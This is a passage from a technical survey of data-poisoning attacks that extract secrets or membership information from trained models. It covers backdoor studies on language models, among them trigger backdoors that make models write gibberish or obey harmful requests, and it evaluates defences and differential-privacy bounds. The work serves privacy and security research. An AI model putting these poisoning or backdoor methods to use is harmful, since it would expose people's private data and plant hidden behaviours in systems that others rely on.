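Suppose an attacker adds copies of a photograph of a ship to the training data, all with the label "truck". They may want the model to get this photograph wrong, or they may want to find out whether somebody else's correctly labelled copy was in the training data. The poisons are the same in both cases. Invented figures show how the two aims can come apart:

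| Probability of "ship" if the photograph was not in the training data | Probability of "ship" if it was | Attacker who wants an error | Attacker who wants to detect the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | succeeds | fails |
| 20% | 80% | fails if the photograph was in the data | succeeds |

An attacker can spot an error from the model's answer alone, but has to compare that answer with those of shadow models to detect the photograph. The attack in the bottom row resembles the one on nearest-neighbour classifiers.

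An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy would judge success by the number of errors on ordinary test photographs. The CIFAR-10 experiment was a weak attack by that standard, since thousands of mislabelled copies lowered the networks' accuracy by only four percentage points. For an attacker who wants private information, even that drop is an unwanted side effect, because it might lead the victim to look for poisons.

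### Label flipping and suffix poisoning

Suffix poisoning transfers label flipping to text by treating whatever follows the prefix as its label.

| | Label flipping | Suffix poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker falsifies | the label of a known photograph | the text after a known prefix |
| What the attacker must know | the photograph, or a near match, and its correct label | the prefix |
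| What the attacker wants to know | whether the photograph was in the training data | which value followed the prefix |
| Copies per target | 1 to 16 | 1 to 128 |
| Effect of varying the falsehood | worse than no poisoning at low false-positive rates | worse than no poisoning |
| Possible answers | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Measure | true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate | exposure in bits |

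The analogy is strongest on consistency, because varied falsehoods spoil both attacks. In text, 64 random numbers can have this effect even though they cover almost none of the million possible values, because a language model predicts a number piece by piece. If each piece is one digit, the 64 numbers contain every digit about six times in each position, so they train the model to spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, much as varied wrong labels do with ten classes.

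Suffix poisoning differs from label flipping in what the attacker doesn't know. Someone who flips the label of a ship image already knows that the correct label is "ship" and needs only a yes-or-no answer. In suffix poisoning, the correct "label" is the secret, and it has a million possible values instead of ten.

This makes the attacker's task much harder. A test that wrongly accepts one non-member in a thousand is strict enough to check whether a single photograph was in the training data. If the attacker applied the same test to every six-digit number, about 1,000 wrong values would pass along with the secret. The attacker would have gained only about 10 of the 19.9 bits needed to identify it. To single out the secret, they would need a false-positive rate below one in a million. For a 16-digit number, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would let through ten trillion wrong values.

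A false label is also easier to spot than a false continuation. Anyone can see that a ship labelled "truck" has the wrong label, but nobody can tell from a form whether the PIN on it is genuine. The zeros and the many identical copies would still look suspicious, but because of how the poisons are designed, not because they are false.

### Poisons with correct labels

Chen and colleagues argue that mislabelled photographs often wouldn't get into a real dataset. Many developers collect pictures without labels and pay people to label them, and some use software to remove obvious mistakes. Chen's team therefore designed a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned photograph has the correct label.

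The attack works on a victim who takes a pretrained network, keeps most of it fixed and trains only a small classifier on top. The fixed part, the feature extractor $g$, turns each picture into a list of numbers. To expose the photographs of aeroplanes in the training data, the attacker takes a picture $x$ of something else, such as a ship, and changes its pixels slightly so that its features resemble those of an aeroplane, $x_{\text{base}}$:

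$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert g(x') - g(x_{\text{base}})\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The constraint stops any colour value from changing by more than 16 steps out of 255. A person still sees a ship and labels it "ship", but the small classifier receives the features of an aeroplane with that label, so the attack is label flipping on features instead of pictures.

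The table gives results for one network, ResNet50, on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 poisons added to 10,000 clean photographs. The ranking score is the chance that the attack scores a random member of the targeted class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | No poisons | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature extractor: ranking score | 0.597 | 0.930 | 0.861 |
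| Fixed feature extractor: true-positive rate at 1% false positives | 1.1% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Extractor also trained: ranking score | 0.584 | 0.942 | 0.592 |
| Extractor also trained: true-positive rate at 1% false positives | 1.3% | 13.4% | 1.3% |

The clean-label attack does nearly as well on the ranking score as the one with wrong labels. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it finds only 1.7% of the members, slightly more than the 1% expected by chance. The poisons help separate members from non-members on average, but make few individual photographs easy to identify. The researchers used a simple membership test without shadow models for these results, and report that poisoning also helps a stronger test.

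The clean-label attack stops working if the victim also trains the feature extractor, even with very small steps. Chen and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network trained on slightly altered pictures learns to ignore the alterations. Once the extractor represents the altered ship as a ship again, the poison acts as an ordinary, correctly labelled picture. The attacker also has to know which extractor the victim uses.

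Both versions require pictures similar to the victim's. The simpler wrong-label attack raised the ranking score by at most 0.07 when the researchers used aeroplane pictures from a different collection, STL-10.

### Attackers who see only the predicted label

Chaudhari and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only a classifier's top answer must limit the number of mislabelled copies, and choose that number separately for each photograph. The average varied a great deal between datasets:

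| Dataset | Copies per target, on average | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Best earlier label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs, 43 classes) | 3.5 | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 22.8% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 52.5% | 3.6% |

The attack worked best on CIFAR-100, where it also needed the fewest poisons. It needed fewer than one per photograph on average, which means that many photographs needed none. With a hundred classes, a network often misclassifies a photograph it has not trained on, so a correct answer is itself a sign that the photograph was in the training data.

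The method uses few poisons but still takes a lot of computation. With up to six rounds of added copies, it trains 112 shadow models, although it can use them for all 500 targets at once. Most of the benefit remains with fewer models. Using one model instead of eight to judge each photograph lowered the true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 22.9% to 13.1%. The attack then needs only 64 queries per target, compared with about 2,500 for the best earlier method.

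An attacker who uses suffix poisoning and sees only generated text can't solve the problem by reducing the number of copies. That works for photographs because an unpoisoned classifier usually labels a ship correctly, so at some number of copies the model still labels a photograph correctly if it was in the training data but not otherwise. An unpoisoned language model hardly ever writes a six-digit secret that it saw once. Using fewer wrong continuations would make the poisoned model behave more like the unpoisoned one, so the secret would still not appear.

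### Properties of the whole dataset

Some attackers want to learn about the dataset as a whole rather than any single record. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) studied such attacks in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, a year before Tramèr and colleagues' paper. In one of their examples, several companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, and one company wants to know how many of the others' emails are negative in tone. A rise in that number near the end of a financial quarter might mean business is bad.

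The attacker contributes negative emails that all carry the label "spam". Let $p$ be the share of poisons in the final dataset, $t$ the share of negative emails among the clean ones, and $q$ the probability that a particular kind of negative email is spam in the clean data. In the poisoned data, that probability becomes

$$q' = \frac{p + t(1-p)\,q}{p + t(1-p)}$$

If negative emails are rare, the poisons make up a large part of them and raise $q'$ a lot. If they are common, the clean emails dilute the poisons. Suppose the attacker supplies 10% of the data and wants to know whether $t$ is 30% or 70%. They pick emails for which $q$ is 0.35:

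| Share of negative emails in the clean data | $q'$ | The filter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.53 | spam |
| 70% | 0.44 | not spam |

The attacker can infer the share from the answer without confidence scores. Real classifiers are less exact, so Chase and colleagues sent 500 to 1,000 queries and trained a small model to interpret the answers.

The researchers tested the attack on census records and Enron emails, mostly with simple classifiers and training sets of 1,000 or 2,000 examples. In each test the attacker had to choose between two given shares, such as 5% and 10% negative emails, so guessing would be right half the time. With 9–10% poisoned examples, the attacker was right more than 90% of the time. The attack even worked on a column of random values that the researchers had added, which was unrelated to the classifier's task. An earlier attack that used no poisoning but had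 access to the model's weights did barely better than guessing on that column.

Too much poisoned data also weakened this attack. In one experiment, the attacker's accuracy began to fall once about 30% of the data was poisoned, because the clean data then had less effect on the model.

Secret extraction relies on memorisation, whereas property inference works best when the model learns general patterns well. Chase and colleagues prove that their property inference attack succeeds against any classifier close enough to the best possible one, provided the data contains enough ambiguous examples. In their experiments, larger training sets helped the attacker, and the attack tended to be less accurate on more complicated networks. They also note that differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, doesn't guarantee protection against this attack, because the attacker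 isn't trying to learn about any one record.

*SNAP* (2022) describes a related attacker, who tries to learn whether the training data contains any record with a certain property. This attacker uses confidence scores but, unlike one using membership inference, doesn't need a complete record. To find a card number this way, they would have to test every possible number, as an attacker using suffix poisoning would.

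### Counts and shares

Researchers report the size of an attack either as a number of poisons or as a share of the training data. Label flipping and suffix poisoning needed well under 1% of the data per target. Furukawa and Oprea needed about 1%. With 50 poisons, near-verbatim extraction for Llama on the mixed dataset was already 3.1 times the unpoisoned rate. Chase and colleagues needed about 10%. Chen and colleagues also used 10% in their main experiments, although 1% raised the ranking score for ResNet50 from 0.60 to 0.71.

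How many more poisons an attacker needs when the victim collects more data depends on how much of the new data bears on the same question as the poisons. Property inference needs a constant share of poisons, so ten times as much data requires ten times as many, because the formula contains their share $p$ and not their number. With 10% poisons, emails with $q$ between 0.31 and 0.42 distinguish the two cases in the example above. With 0.1%, the range shrinks to between 0.498 and 0.499, and an attacker would struggle to find suitable emails or a classifier precise enough to react to them.

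Clean training data contains almost nothing about a backdoor's trigger, so the poisoned examples are the only ones that teach the model what to do when the trigger appears, however much clean data there is.

### Backdoors with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then had a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with a working backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

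The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attacker needed.

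The Pythia model had to see more poisons in total to learn the backdoor when a single training batch contained many of them, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, neural phishing uses its poisons efficiently, because it puts one in each batch. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisons.

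### Poisoning that survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, did, with models of up to 7 billion parameters that they trained on 100 billion tokens. They made 0.1% of the tokens poison, then trained the models to be helpful and harmless. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

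| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Survived chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | yes |
| Repeating the user's prompt | yes | yes |
| Obeying harmful requests | yes | no |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | no | yes |

The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or one million, were poison. That is not far above the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. An attacker may also be able to reach the usual 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. The researchers estimate that editing Wikipedia pages shortly before someone copies them could poison up to 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset.

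Poisoning a model so that it repeats its prompt is also an attack on privacy, but it exposes text in the prompt, such as a company's hidden instructions, rather than memorised training data. A model poisoned this way would not reveal a card number from a fine-tuning dataset unless the number also appeared in the prompt.

### Why the backdoor results do not settle the question for secrets

These results suggest that an attacker could prepare a very large model for secret extraction with a few hundred documents. But the model must also learn the victim's record, and the attacker can't control how often that appears in the training data. In the backdoor experiments, the attacker wrote every example of the behaviour and could repeat it 250 times, whereas a secret may occur only once.

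In suffix poisoning, the victim's prefix, like a trigger, hardly occurs in the clean data, so a fixed number of copies might well make a model of any size expect zeros after it. But the attack also needs the single genuine record to leave a trace strong enough to lift one value above a million others. In the GPT-2 experiment, the record was part of a dataset of three million tokens. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens, where the same record would be almost 90,000 times rarer. At that scale the model may not learn the record at all, as with the single phrases in Google's Smart Compose. If so, no number of poisons can expose the secret unless they also cause the model to learn it.

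The extraction experiments described above give conflicting hints about how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Furukawa and Oprea's results tentatively suggest that a fixed number is enough, while in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiments the ratio of poisoned to ordinary examples matters.

The evidence on persistence is more encouraging for an attacker who uses neural phishing, since the safest time to poison is before the victim's fine-tuning begins. Zhang, Rando and colleagues show that a planted behaviour can last that long even if it needs no trigger. But their results on harmful requests show that some behaviours don't last, and nobody has tested whether a habit of memorising numbers would. Souly and colleagues note that more complex behaviours might require more poisons.

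Bouaziz and colleagues come closest to combining a small poisoning budget with secrets. Their method is designed to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody trained on the data, and it still had an effect when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. But the owner invents the secret, so the method doesn't help to find secrets that belong to someone else.

Researchers could settle the question by planting a secret a fixed number of times, adding a fixed number of poisons, and measuring exposure as the clean data and the model grow. They would also need unpoisoned models of each size for comparison, because larger models memorise more and larger datasets dilute the secret.

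### All the cases

The table lists the main attacks by what they require. For attacks on image and tabular data, the second column gives the attacker's knowledge of the target in place of the prefix. The results use different measures, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack. They also don't always come from the largest model. "TPR" and "FPR" are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

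| Attack and attacker's control | Knowledge of the prefix or target | What the attacker sees | Poisons | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, Tramèr and colleagues: adds data | whole photograph | confidence scores | 8 per target | small image networks | TPR 7% → 59% at 0.1% FPR |
| Class-wide flipping, Chen and colleagues: adds data | similar photographs | confidence scores | 10% of clean data | image networks | ranking score 0.69 → 0.93 for one class |
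| Adaptive flipping, Chaudhari and colleagues: adds data | whole photograph | labels | 1.4 per target | VGG-16 image network | TPR 22.8% at 1% FPR |
| Property inference, Chase and colleagues: adds data | general distribution of the data | labels | 9–10% of data | network with six hidden layers | right over 90% of the time between two shares |
| Suffix poisoning, Tramèr and colleagues: adds data | exact prefix | probabilities | 64 per secret | small GPT-2 | exposure 7.4 → 9.2 bits |
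| Suffix and prefix poisoning, Tramèr and colleagues: adds data, chooses prefix | exact prefix | probabilities | 64 per secret | small GPT-2 | exposure 7.4 → 11.4 bits |
| Neural phishing, Panda and colleagues: adds data before the secret | almost none when poisoning, exact prefix or similar when querying | text | 50 | 6.9 billion | 0% → 10% of 12-digit numbers |
| Loss landscape poisoning, Al Mamun and colleagues: adds data | exact prefix | text | about 100 per secret | 13 billion | 54–100% of secrets above probability 0.5 |
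| The same, one federated client in ten | exact prefix | text | 10,000 for 100 secrets | 13 billion | 83–100% of secrets above probability 0.5 |
| The same, altered training objective | exact prefix | text | about 100 per secret | 13 billion | 99–100% of secrets above probability 0.5 |
| Topic requests, Furukawa and Oprea: adds data | subject area | text | 100, plus 100 ordinary examples | 14 billion | near-verbatim questions 2.4% → 8.4% |
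| Traps, Feng and Tramèr: sets base model's weights | none | fine-tuned weights | none | BERT-base | 13 complete questions in a list of 16 reconstructions |
| Abnormal losses, Wen and colleagues: trains base model | whole record | loss | none | 2.7 billion | TPR 4.9% → 87.4% at 1% FPR |
| Unlearning, Rashid and colleagues: trains base model | first fifth of the record | text | none | 7 billion | 8 → 32 of 500 personal records |
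| Malicious provider, Zhang, Sun and colleagues: trains base model | common opening words | text | none | 32 billion | up to 76.3% of questions word for word |
| Backdoor, Souly and colleagues: adds data | not needed | text | 250 documents | 13 billion | gibberish after a trigger, no training data extracted |
| Persistent poisoning, Zhang, Rando and colleagues: adds data | not needed | text | 0.1% of tokens | 7 billion | three of four behaviours survive, no training data extracted |
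| Planted secret, Bouaziz and colleagues: adds data | invents prompt and secret | 20 likeliest tokens | under 0.005% of tokens | 1.4 billion | model learns the poisoner's own secret |

Among attackers who can only add data, all those who recover an exact number need a query that at least resembles the text before the number. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker does not need such a query, but the questions it recovers may contain wrong digits.

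## Which defences work, and what differential privacy guarantees

Most attackers who add data need a company to train on text from strangers, so the obvious defence is to screen that text before training.

### Filtering out the poisons

Furukawa and Oprea tried four filters on their own topic requests, with 100 poisons hidden among 5,040 honest records. Three were anomaly detectors, which pick out text unlike the rest, and the fourth was a language model that rated the quality of each record. The researchers set each detector to flag the most unusual 2% of the text because that was the true share of poisons, which a real company wouldn't know.

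The best detector, CVDD, reached an F1 score of 0.378 when it read only the replies. F1 combines precision (0.369), the share of flagged records that are poisons, with recall (0.388), the share of poisons that are flagged. That means CVDD caught 38 of 98 distinct poisoned replies and wrongly flagged 65 honest ones. CVDD probably did best on replies because a poisoned reply is a question, whereas most replies are answers.

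The language-model judge scored 0.024, while flagging records at random would score about 0.02. The judge was instructed to look for irrelevant, unsafe or confidential content, and an ordinary mathematics question is none of these.

About 60 poisons would get past the best filter. Furukawa and Oprea do not report extraction rates after filtering, but in their earlier tests, attacks with 50 poisons extracted as much from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as attacks with 100.

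A simpler check might have worked better. The poisons cover only five topics, so the 100 requests probably contain only five different instructions. After the researchers removed duplicates, a detector that read only instructions flagged 40% of the poisoned ones, which is consistent with two out of five. A company that counted repeated instructions, or looked for replies that also appear as questions elsewhere in the data, could have caught nearly all of these poisons. An attacker who expected the check could reword the requests, but training on the answers alone doesn't depend on detecting the poisons.

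In federated learning the server can't read the clients' data, so it has to filter their updates instead. Al Mamun and colleagues tested four such filters against one malicious client in ten, with GPT-2 Small as the model:

| Filter | What it compares | Removed the malicious client? | Removed honest clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Krum | distance between updates | no | yes |
| FreqFed | frequency patterns in the updates | no | no |
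| Mesas | several statistical tests and distances | yes | yes, several per round |
| AlignIns | direction of each update | yes | no |

M-Krum averages only the updates that lie closest to the others. Even when it kept just three of the ten updates, it kept the malicious one. AlignIns stopped the attack completely, presumably because a client that raises the loss on its data pushes the model in an unusual direction. The malicious client in this test did not try to disguise that direction, so the result may not hold against one that does.

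### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicate documents would reduce the 64 identical copies in suffix poisoning to one. The attacker could respond by varying the text around the prefix and ending while keeping both fixed, since varying the ending would spoil the attack. A filter that compares whole documents would then miss the copies, but a search for long repeated passages would still find the 500-character prefix.

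Deduplication does little against the other attacks on language models because their poisoned examples already differ from one another. Each decoy in loss landscape poisoning is a different number, each topic request is paired with a different question, and neural phishing works without identical copies.

Removing repeats of the secret itself is more useful, because repetition greatly increased extraction in both neural phishing and the attack by Rashid and colleagues. But the copies of a leaked key often sit in different files or conversations, so a company has to search for the key rather than for repeated documents. Once it can find the key, it may as well delete every copy. This works for access keys in a recognisable format, but PINs and passwords are hard to search for because they look like any other number or word.

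### Capping the loss

Label flipping works because it makes the victim's correctly labelled photograph look like an extreme mistake, so training on it changes the model strongly. Tramèr and colleagues tried to limit this effect by capping the loss of each example at a value $C$. If an example's loss $\ell$ is above the cap, its effect on the model is multiplied by $C/\ell$. For example, if the poisons have cut the model's confidence in "ship" to 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, and a cap of 1 reduces the photograph's effect to about a seventh.

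On CIFAR-10, a cap of 1 made the targeted attack much weaker. One mislabelled copy still helped the attacker a little, but at low false-positive rates the attack did worse with more copies than with no poisoning. But the cap barely affected ordinary membership inference and had no effect on the attacker who supplies half the data.

A much tighter cap of 0.001 reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance. Poisoning then helped the attack again, raising the true-positive rate up to threefold. Test accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, a 45% increase in errors.

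The researchers did not test loss capping on language models. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on each one, so a cap of 1 on every token would cut a random digit's contribution to the gradient by more than half. The model should then memorise secrets more slowly, but it would also learn rare names and unusual words more slowly, to the same degree.

### Secure multiparty computation

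Secure multiparty computation hides each hospital's records from the other, but it doesn't stop the trained model from revealing information about them. For some computations, what the output reveals is harmless. In a classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer, and the answer always reveals exactly one bit. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is much harder to work out in advance how much a neural network will reveal.

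The encryption also hinders other defences, since a hospital that can't see its partner's records can't check them for poisons. The partners therefore need a training method that limits leakage even when half the data is poisoned.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy provides such a limit. Let $A$ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

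$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that the change exceeds that limit, and developers normally set it far below one divided by the number of records.

DP-SGD is the usual algorithm for achieving differential privacy. At each training step, it computes each example's gradient separately, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The limit restricts how much one example can affect the model, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Adding more noise lowers $\varepsilon$, while training for more steps raises it.

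The differential privacy inequality holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. It also covers anything that someone later computes from the model, including generated text, a calibrated score or a ranking of a million candidates.

### How many secrets an attacker can guess

The definition leads directly to a limit on secret extraction. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of $M$ values and appears in a single record. Let $D_s$ be the training data, poisons included, when the secret is $s$, and let $D_0$ be the same data without the victim's record. The attacker studies the trained model and produces a list $G$ of $n$ guesses. Applying the inequality to the outcome "$s$ is on the list" gives

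$$\Pr[s\in G \text{ after training on } D_s] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[s\in G \text{ after training on } D_0] + \delta$$

A model trained on $D_0$ has had no contact with the secret. Averaged over all $M$ possible secrets, a list of $n$ guesses made from that model contains the right one with probability $n/M$. The same average on the left-hand side is the attacker's real chance of success, so

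$$\Pr[\text{secret is among } n \text{ guesses}] \;\le\; \frac{n\,e^{\varepsilon}}{M} + \delta$$

The poisons drop out because they are the same in $D_s$ and $D_0$, since the attacker had to write them without knowing the secret. The same argument holds if the attacker uses shadow models, chooses the prefix or tampers with the base model, because none of these depends on the secret either.

If some values are more likely than others, as with PINs that people choose themselves, $n/M$ becomes the chance of guessing the secret in $n$ attempts without any model. Differential privacy can't lower that chance, so a common PIN such as 1234 remains easy to guess.

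The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and about 2,981 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The table gives the highest possible success rates, leaving out $\delta$:

| Secret | Guesses | Without a model | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.3% |
| Six digits | 100 | 0.01% | 0.07% | 30% |
| Nine digits | 1 | 0.0000001% | 0.0000007% | 0.0003% |
| Nine digits | 100 | 0.00001% | 0.00007% | 0.03% |

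For long secrets, $\delta$ can matter more than $\varepsilon$. With $\delta$ at one in 100,000, the limit for a single guess at a nine-digit number cannot fall below 0.001%, which is over a thousand times the figure in the table for $\varepsilon = 2$.

The strongest GPT-2 attack found 42% of secrets within 100 guesses, compared with 10% without poisoning. Training at $\varepsilon = 2$ would have ruled out both success rates, while training at $\varepsilon = 8$ would have ruled out only the 42% rate.

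The limit also translates into exposure. Leaving out $\delta$ again, the median exposure can be at most

$$1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

which is 3.9 bits at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 12.5 bits at $\varepsilon = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee would therefore still permit the median of 12.1 bits that the strongest GPT-2 attack reached.

These are ceilings, and a real attacker may get nowhere near them. They apply to each attacker and each secret, however clever the poisons.

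### Secrets that appear in several records

The guarantee is for one record. If $k$ records contain the secret, the derivation has to remove them one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ then becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$, and $\delta$ grows as well:

$$\Pr[\text{secret is among } n \text{ guesses}] \;\le\; \frac{n\,e^{k\varepsilon}}{M} + \delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big)$$

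With 100 guesses, and without the $\delta$ term, the ceilings rise very quickly:

| Records with the secret | Six digits, ε = 2 | Nine digits, ε = 2 | Six digits, ε = 8 | Nine digits, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.00007% | 30% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.0005% | no limit | 89% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.004% | no limit | no limit |
| 5 | no limit | 0.2% | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

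"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer guarantees any protection. The secret may still be hard to extract.

Several passes over the same record don't count as repeats, since $\varepsilon$ already covers the whole training run. The attacker's copies of the prefix don't count either, because they don't contain the secret. An attacker would already have to know the secret to raise $k$.

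A company can treat everything that one person contributed as a single record. This protects a card number that its owner typed five times, but not a password that five colleagues each pasted into a chatbot. If each copy counted as a record, the lending company's cloud key, which appeared about 18 times in a public chat collection, would be far outside the guarantee at either value of $\varepsilon$. Deduplicating secrets is therefore worthwhile even for a company that trains with differential privacy.

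### A claim to have evaded the guarantee

Al Mamun and colleagues claim that loss landscape poisoning can get round differential privacy. They agree that DP-SGD stops the model from writing the secret, which it never did in their test at any noise level. But they argue that the pit in the loss around the secret survives, because the clipping and the noise affect the secret and its neighbours alike. To find the pit, they give each candidate $c$ the score

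$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\text{average loss on values near } c \;-\; \text{loss on } c}{\text{loss on } c}$$

and rank the candidates from highest to lowest. They tested this on one nine-digit number in GPT-2 Small, with the attacker who can alter the training objective. The Z-score in the table is the number of standard deviations by which the secret's score exceeds the average score of the wrong candidates.

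| Noise | ε | Validation loss | Z-score | Position of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | top 100, not top 50 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | top 100, not top 50 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | top 50, not top 5 |
| 0.01 | infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | top 5, not first |
| 0.001 | infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | first |
| 0.0001 | infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | first |

The secret ranks first only in the rows where $\varepsilon$ is infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee for the attack to break. Values of 100 and 500 also give no guarantee in practice, because differential privacy limits probability ratios to about $e^{\varepsilon}$, and $e^{100}$ has 44 digits.

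Only the row for $\varepsilon = 10$ comes close to a meaningful setting, and the attack failed there. A Z-score of −0.67 means that the secret scored below the average wrong candidate. The secret, a nine-digit number, still ranked in the top 100, but there were at most about 320 candidates. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates, but this maximum follows from the Z-score. By Cantelli's inequality, at least 31% of any set of values lie no lower than 0.67 standard deviations below the average, and at most 99 wrong candidates ranked above the secret.

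The attacker was therefore choosing from a short list that contained the secret, not from a billion numbers. Picking 100 values at random from a list of 320 would include the secret 31% of the time. For the full billion, the formula above caps the chance of success within 100 guesses at 0.2% when $\varepsilon = 10$, and a single test on a short list can't contradict that cap.

The short list also makes one of the results at infinite $\varepsilon$ look better than it is. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 1.7 million of a billion wrong numbers would rank ahead of a secret with a Z-score of 2.92. The Z-score of 17.62 in the last row, however, would probably put the secret first even among a billion.

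Differential privacy limits a record's influence on the shape of the loss around the secret as well as on the model's weights. An attacker calculates that shape from the weights, or from losses that the weights determine, and the guarantee covers anything calculated from them. Al Mamun and colleagues are therefore mistaken in their general argument that differential privacy limits the influence on the weights but not on the shape. The one real gap is that an attacker who can rewrite the training objective might also switch off the clipping or the noise, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

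The experiment shows that using DP-SGD means very little by itself. In the last row, the company ran DP-SGD and kept a useful model, but had no protection. A company that says it trained privately should say what $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ it used, and what it counted as a record.

### Why loose values of ε are risky

Companies often choose a large $\varepsilon$ because they assume the theory is too pessimistic. Feng and Tramèr mention a production language model with an $\varepsilon$ above 8. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every training step and a weight that changes only if the target record is present. Real attackers usually see only the finished model, and ordinary weights respond to many records, so it seemed reasonable to expect far less leakage than the theory allows.

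That reassurance does not hold for their tampered base models. The attacker again uses a unit that responds to only one chosen example, and makes the unit's output very large. DP-SGD shrinks the example's gradient to the permitted length, but nearly all of that gradient now falls on the weights attached to that unit. If the example is in the data, its gradients keep adding up in the same direction while the random noise partly cancels out, so the attacker can still detect the change.

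In a test on a small image network with part of its weights frozen, the leakage came close to the theoretical maximum but never exceeded it. The guarantee held, but the assumption that attackers would fall well short of the maximum was wrong in this case.

For membership inference, the definition gives

$$\text{true-positive rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

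At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$ limits an attacker to finding at most 0.74% of members, plus $\delta$. Label flipping found 59% of members on CIFAR-10 without private training, and any $\varepsilon$ below about 6.4 would rule out that result. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the bound exceeds 100% and so sets no limit, and the attacker could detect almost every member.

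The risk to a secret depends on its length. At $\varepsilon = 8$, again leaving out $\delta$, an attacker who reached the ceiling and made 100 guesses would have a 0.03% chance of finding a nine-digit number that appears once, and a 30% chance of finding a six-digit one. A company that takes its base model from a stranger should assume that the attacker can reach the ceiling, and choose $\varepsilon$ for the shortest secret it wants to protect.

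A company could also forgo the guarantee of differential privacy and measure leakage with canaries. Tramèr and colleagues warn that ordinary canaries may underestimate leakage, because a few poisoned examples can make a typical record as exposed as an outlier. An audit would have to include poisoned canaries, and it would still cover only the attacks the auditor had thought of.

### What private training costs

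Al Mamun and colleagues report that differential privacy made their model much worse. Without poisoning, its validation loss rose from 0.68 with almost no noise to 4.77 at $\varepsilon = 10$. The typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 51% to less than 1%, which made the model useless. But this was one small model, and they were testing an attack, not trying to train the best private model they could.

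VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, is a better guide to what careful private training can achieve. Google trained it from scratch at $\varepsilon = 2$ and a $\delta$ of about $10^{-10}$, and reports that it performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a secret that occurs in many sequences gets much less protection, as in the table of repeated secrets.

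Five years is a long time in this field, and few companies would accept such a gap for a general chatbot. Private training is more promising for fine-tuning, because the base model has already learned the language from public data and only the private records need protection. Most of the attacks on language models also target those records.

### Whether unlearning removes a secret

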